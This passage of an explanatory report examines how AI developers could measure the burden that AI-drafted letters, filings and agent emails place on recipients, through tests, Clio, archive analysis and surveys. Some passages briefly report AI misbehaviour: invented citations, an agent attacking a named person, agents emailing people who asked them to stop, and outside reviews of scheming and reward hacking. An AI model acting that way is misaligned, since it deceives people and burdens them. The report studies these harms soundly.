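The developer then has to compare this cost with what senders gain. Both grow with the number of messages sent, so the share of drafts sent affects the size of the net result but not whether it is positive. The result is positive if the average message gains the sender more than it costs recipients. If recipients' time is worth £30 an hour, a message costs them £2.80 with the low values, £12.70 with the middle ones and £54 with the high ones. If the average sender gains £20 by saving an hour of writing, the drafts do more good than harm in the middle case and much more harm than good in the high one.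 The developer cannot tell from the chat log which case is real.

The sum also includes time spent on letters that people would have written without the assistant. To find how much time the assistant adds, the developer must subtract the time recipients would have spent on those letters anyway, which requires a comparison with people or places that don't have the tool. Hours of reading and checking don't reflect delays to others in the queue or damage to reputations, so the developer must measure those separately.

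### Testing drafts before release

A developer can estimate the chance of a false claim before anyone uses a new model. It can ask the model to draft realistic documents, such as a tenant's complaint, a court motion and a security report, and grade the drafts as a recipient would. Software can check that each cited law or case exists and that each quotation appears in the cited source. A grader can compare every accusation with what the user said and mark any that the model made harsher. To measure needless length, the grader can delete everything that would not affect the recipient's decision and record how much is left.

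Suppose 60 of 1,000 test drafts contain a false claim. The true rate for requests like these is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. That range would reduce this term's uncertainty in the table from 108,000 hours to about 18,000. The developer could also compare two versions of a model and release the one that makes less work for recipients.

A model could score well by citing no law, which would fail a tenant who needs one particular regulation. The graders should also judge whether the letter makes her case. Even a good test cannot show what users change before sending. Real requests are also messier than test ones, because people return to a chat over several days, leave out awkward facts and ask for a stronger version.

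Developers' published tests mostly measure things other than harm to third parties. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources. It scored the reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and carbon emissions. It left out effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used, so it did not cover recipients' workload, such as a caseworker's backlog. A developer can still test whether a model invents regulations without knowing where the letter will go, because that error is in the draft itself.

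### Analysing chats without reading them

After release, the developer can study real requests. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built to do this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and description. Clio then discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information. Analysts see the remaining clusters, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

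In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to count complaints, court papers and accusations every week. The count would be accurate enough for the first term of the sum.

Clio can also find patterns that no single conversation reveals. It exposed a network of automated accounts using Claude to generate spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned the accounts. A thousand honest complaints to one office form a similar pattern because each looks harmless alone.

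But the privacy rules could hide that pattern. Tamkin and colleagues count anything that identifies a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees, as private information. Clio's ordinary results might show that many people were writing to landlords or software projects, but not that they were all writing to the same seven maintainers. If the minimum cluster size were 50 conversations, a property manager named in 40 complaints would not appear. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it drops the size limits and the final privacy check, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results. It could run a similar restricted search for overloaded recipients, though most of the people writing to them would have done nothing wrong.

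Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio shows conversations but not their effects, and that it is not useful for finding rare but serious cases. Their published results also exclude business customers, who may send many messages through their own products.

Some conversations contain evidence of what happened after a message was drafted. A user may paste in a housing office's reply and ask how to answer it, as parents reportedly do with letters from schools. Clio could count how often users mention having sent a draft, receiving a reply or learning that a citation was false. These users would not be typical, because someone whose complaint succeeded has less reason to come back. The counts would still give a minimum for the share of drafts that are sent, and a rise in reports of false citations after a new release would be an early warning.

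### Estimating how much of an archive AI wrote

Some recipients publish what they receive, as the CFPB does with many of the complaints people send it. A developer or anyone else can estimate how much of such an archive AI wrote, and does not need to judge any individual letter to do so.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) developed the method for reviews of scientific papers. It relies on the fact that language models use certain words more often than people do. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 1.8% of an archive's sentences, then about 20% of them are machine-written, because 80% × 1% + 20% × 5% = 1.8%. The method can't identify which sentences those are, because people use the word too.

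The full method uses all the adjectives together. The researchers take human text from before ChatGPT and have a model write text of the same kind. For each adjective *t*, they work out *p*(*t*), the share of human sentences that contain it, and *q*(*t*), the share of machine sentences that do. The probability that a human sentence has exactly the adjectives found in sentence *x* is then:

*P*(*x*) = product of *p*(*t*) for each adjective in *x* × product of 1 − *p*(*t*) for each adjective not in *x*

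*Q*(*x*) is the same calculation with *q*(*t*). If a share α of the archive is machine-written, its sentences come from the mixture (1 − α)*P* + α*Q*. The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole archive most probable, which means the value that gives the largest total for:

*L*(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over every sentence in the archive.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 687,241 consumer complaints sent to the CFPB and 537,413 company press releases, among other texts.

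| Archive | Estimated AI share, late 2023 | Estimated AI share, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August) |
| Press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September) |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September) |

These figures are shares of sentences, so they don't measure how many complaints AI helped write. If AI wrote 18% of the sentences, it may have written 18% of the complaints in full, or half of the sentences in 36% of them.

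The researchers checked the method on mixtures they had made. It estimated an AI share of 1.8% for complaints that contained no AI text and 17.1% when the true share was 15%. By that test, the 17.7% estimate for August 2024 is about two points too high. But the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily or that closely resembles human writing, so the researchers suggest treating their results as a lower bound. Shin and colleagues' figure of 9.8% for the same archive is compatible with these results, because they counted only the clearest cases.

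Counting the texts that a detector flags is simpler but can go badly wrong. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested several detectors on mixtures of human and AI text. With three of them, the estimated share hardly changed when the true share did. If a detector's error rates are known, they can be used to correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

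Suppose a detector flags 18% of letters, and it wrongly flags 2% of human letters and catches 82% of AI ones. The true share of AI letters is then (18 − 2) ÷ (82 − 2), or 20%. But error rates vary with the kind of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that one detector, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English. The researchers therefore combined two detectors, estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page, and checked for false positives on pages from before 2022.

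They estimate that 24% of the web pages that crawlers can collect contained AI text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. AI use in consumer complaints seemed to level off in 2024. Liang and colleagues thought this might mean either that adoption had peaked or that AI text had become harder to recognise. Faster growth on the web makes a lasting peak less likely, although people write web pages and complaints for different reasons.

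None of these estimates shows which company's assistant wrote the text, whether the text was true, or how long anyone spent reading it. Recipients could supply some of this information, because the method can compare groups of documents. In the study of scientific reviews, the estimated share of AI-written text was higher among reviewers who did not answer the authors' replies. An ombudsman could run the same calculation on its own files, without sending them to anyone, and compare the AI share in complaints that took a day to resolve with the share in those that took a month.

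### Matching recipients' records to model releases

Many recipients record outcomes that developers don't see. Courts keep dockets, ombudsmen record which complaints they uphold, and curl publishes its verdicts on security reports. A developer could check whether these records change after it releases a new model. If the model invents fewer sources, for example, Charlotin's database should eventually gain fewer cases.

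The difficulty is attributing the change to one model. Suppose a housing office receives 1,000 complaints a month, 200 of them written with AI, including 60 with one developer's assistant. If 10% of the AI-assisted letters and 2% of the others contain a false claim, the office receives 36 false claims a month. The developer then releases a model that makes half as many false claims, so the number in its letters falls from six a month to three, and the office's total falls from 36 to 33. Chance alone moves that total by about six in a typical month. To be reasonably sure of the improvement, the office would need about 31 months of records from before the release and another 31 from after it, and by then every developer would have released several more models.

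If each letter named the tool that helped write it, the office would need only four months of data on each side to compare six false claims a month with three. Recipients seldom have this information, because most court orders do not name the tool and senders may not admit to using AI. Software that looks for an AI style does not solve the problem. Cohen-Sasson writes that the aim of flagging court complaints was "not to prove individual AI use", and a flag gives even less reason to blame a particular company.

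Attribution is easy when the developer sends the messages itself. After curl's maintainers judged the 45 vulnerabilities in the OSS-Scanner batch, Anthropic could learn exactly how many of its findings were real. For messages that users send, a developer could arrange for a few ombudsmen or courts to invite people to name the assistant they used and promise that the answer would not affect their case. Some would not answer, but the developer would learn the outcomes of the other cases.

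### Testing a feature at random

A developer can avoid much of the guesswork about a new feature's effects by choosing at random who gets it first. Suppose it has built a check that looks up every citation in a draft court filing. It could turn the check on for a randomly chosen half of the users who ask for such filings, and for the other half three months later. Everyone would keep the assistant throughout.

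To find the filings, the developer could ask users in both groups for permission to look up their cases in the public record. If the check cut the share of filings with a false citation from 10% to 5%, about 430 filings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would be fair for the users who agree, but they may be more careful than those who refuse, so the effect might be larger or smaller among other users.

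Another option is to randomise whole court districts. Researchers could then sample filings from the public record and look up the citations without identifying any user. This protects privacy but needs far more data. If the assistant helped with a tenth of filings, halving its errors would lower a district's overall error rate by half a percentage point, perhaps from 3% to 2.5%. Detecting that would take about 17,000 filings in each group, and more if the districts already differed much. Software can look up the citations in that many filings, though someone would have to pay for access to the documents.

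Some effects appear only when everyone in an area gets the feature. If half of a housing office's complainants send shorter letters, the queue moves faster for the other half too, so comparing the two halves would miss much of the benefit. To measure it, the developer would have to compare offices, making short letters the assistant's default in some areas and not in others.

Tracking what happens after a draft is used can also reveal that a popular feature causes losses. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and Horton of employers who had AI write the first draft of a job advertisement. These employers may have received more applications but were less likely to hire anyone. A chat log would contain only the employer's request and the finished advertisement, so the developer could not see from it that applicants had spent time applying for jobs that went unfilled.

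### Asking the people who receive the messages

Reading time is the largest uncertainty in the table and one of the easiest to reduce. A developer could pay an independent research group to recruit caseworkers, court clerks and software maintainers and have each of them time the next ten messages they handle. They should time every message, whether or not they suspect AI, because people often guess wrong about which messages involved AI and tend to remember the worst examples. The researchers could ask the senders instead. If times typically vary by about 20 minutes, 400 AI-assisted letters would give an average accurate to within two minutes and shrink the table's range for reading time from 367,000 hours to about 26,000. The letters would have to come from many offices, because offices differ.

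To estimate what share of drafted complaints are sent, the developer has to ask users. It could ask a random thousand of them, a week after they requested a complaint, whether they had sent it and how much they had changed it. If all of them answered, the estimated share would be accurate to within about three percentage points. In practice, many would not answer, and those who had sent the complaint might be more willing to reply.

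Surveys are poor at finding rare, serious harms, such as a false accusation that gets someone fired. To find these, a developer needs a way for outsiders to report messages. A recipient could paste in the text and describe what happened, and the developer could search its records for a matching draft. Scott Shambaugh could have made such a report after an AI agent attacked him, although each company whose model the agent used might have had a record of only part of what happened.

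The number of reports would not show how common a harm is. Most recipients don't know which assistant wrote a message, and many would not bother to report a harm. A well-publicised channel would also receive more reports than an obscure one, even if its developer's model caused less harm. Individual reports are more useful for finding faults that nobody had thought to test for.

The channel would need protection against misuse. A property manager might report a tenant's truthful complaint, hoping the developer would close her account. The developer should not confirm to him that she used its assistant or penalise her on his word. It could use the report to look for a pattern, and tell him only that it had received the report.

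### Agents that send messages themselves

When an agent sends emails itself, the developer may not have to estimate what share of drafts are sent. A developer that also runs the mailbox can count bounced messages, replies asking the agent to stop, and messages to people who never answer. These signals would have quickly exposed some of AI Village's problems, since emails to invented addresses bounce and Guido van Rossum clearly told the agent to "Stop".

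Other signals are harder to get. If an agent writes from the user's own email account, spam reports usually go to the email provider, not the developer. A recipient who doesn't reply could be grateful, annoyed or away. Bounces and replies also don't show how long anyone spent reading, although a long reply suggests it was more than a few seconds.

Developers see even less when other companies build the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not tell whether all the actions were real or some were part of a test, whether a person reviewed them afterwards, or which actions belonged to the same task. Its privacy rules also prevented staff from checking Claude's classifications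 against the underlying data.

Claude rated each action's risk from 1 to 10. Agents that automatically sent meeting reminders scored an average of 1.7, which is reasonable for a single reminder. But scoring each action separately cannot show that one person has received forty reminders. To detect this, the developer would need to count messages per recipient, which it could do with scrambled addresses that staff cannot read.

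The same study found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still supervising it. Interrupting works well for programming, where the user can usually undo a mistake, but it doesn't help once an email has been sent. If people who use agents for correspondence develop the same habits, recipients will lose some of the protection that approval gives them.

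### What developers publish and outside assessors examine

By December 2026 developers had published a good deal about what users do and gain. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and, by comparing the tasks with paid freelance jobs, estimated that the value of the typical task had risen by about 25% in seven months. Neither this study nor the studies of Clio and agents estimates how much time recipients spend on AI-drafted messages or how often a draft falsely accuses someone. Anthropic's account of banning the spam network concerns harm to outsiders, but it describes enforcement without estimating the size of the harm.

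Information about effects after release is generally scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the use and impact of released models were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers also changed the questions and added new companies, so greater secrecy does not explain the whole fall. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more if it chooses to. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) similarly found that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI tests, while reports of AI incidents are increasing.

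OpenAI has recently given outside assessors more access, but to study other risks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended. OpenAI also had outside groups test GPT-5 in areas such as scheming, laboratory planning and hacking.

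These subjects overlap only slightly with harm to recipients. A model that knowingly presents an invented law as real is deceiving its user, and Transluce's review could be relevant to that. But an honest, obedient model can still burden recipients, for example by writing a 27-page complaint about bin collection. The assessors have reason to put the worst risks first, especially in a pilot of a few weeks or months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An assessor studying recipients would need less access to the model's inner workings but more access to usage data, and would have to do much of the work in housing offices and courts.

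### Privacy and the incentive not to look

Nearly every way of linking a draft to its effects could expose someone's private information. A tenant asking for a letter may tell the assistant about her debts or her health. The manager she names and anyone who replies to an agent's email never agreed to the developer's terms. Removing names may not be enough to protect these people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can be extracted from summaries like Clio's, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards offer no formal guarantee.

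A university or statistics agency could hold the linked records instead. The developer would supply a coded list of which volunteers had a feature, the office would supply the outcomes of their complaints, and the university or agency would return only totals for each group. This would keep the complaints from the developer and the chats from the office. Whoever held the records would still need to take care with small groups, since a total for three tenants in one building could reveal a lot about each of them.

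Developers can also use privacy as an excuse for not studying these effects. Privacy limits what a developer can learn from chat logs, but it doesn't prevent test drafts, paid surveys of caseworkers or studies of public court records. A better explanation for the lack of such studies is that the developer would pay for them while other people got most of the benefit. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said of environmental costs that companies do not want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything". The researchers interviewed only ten people, but the reports they examined fit this explanation. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 out of 3 for detail, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations.

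Liability could make the problem worse, since a developer that counted its assistant's baseless filings would create evidence for plaintiffs such as Nippon Life. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith, along with standard templates that make the results comparable. The protection would have to cover measuring the harm but not the harm itself, or a developer could escape responsibility for a fault by reporting it without fixing it.
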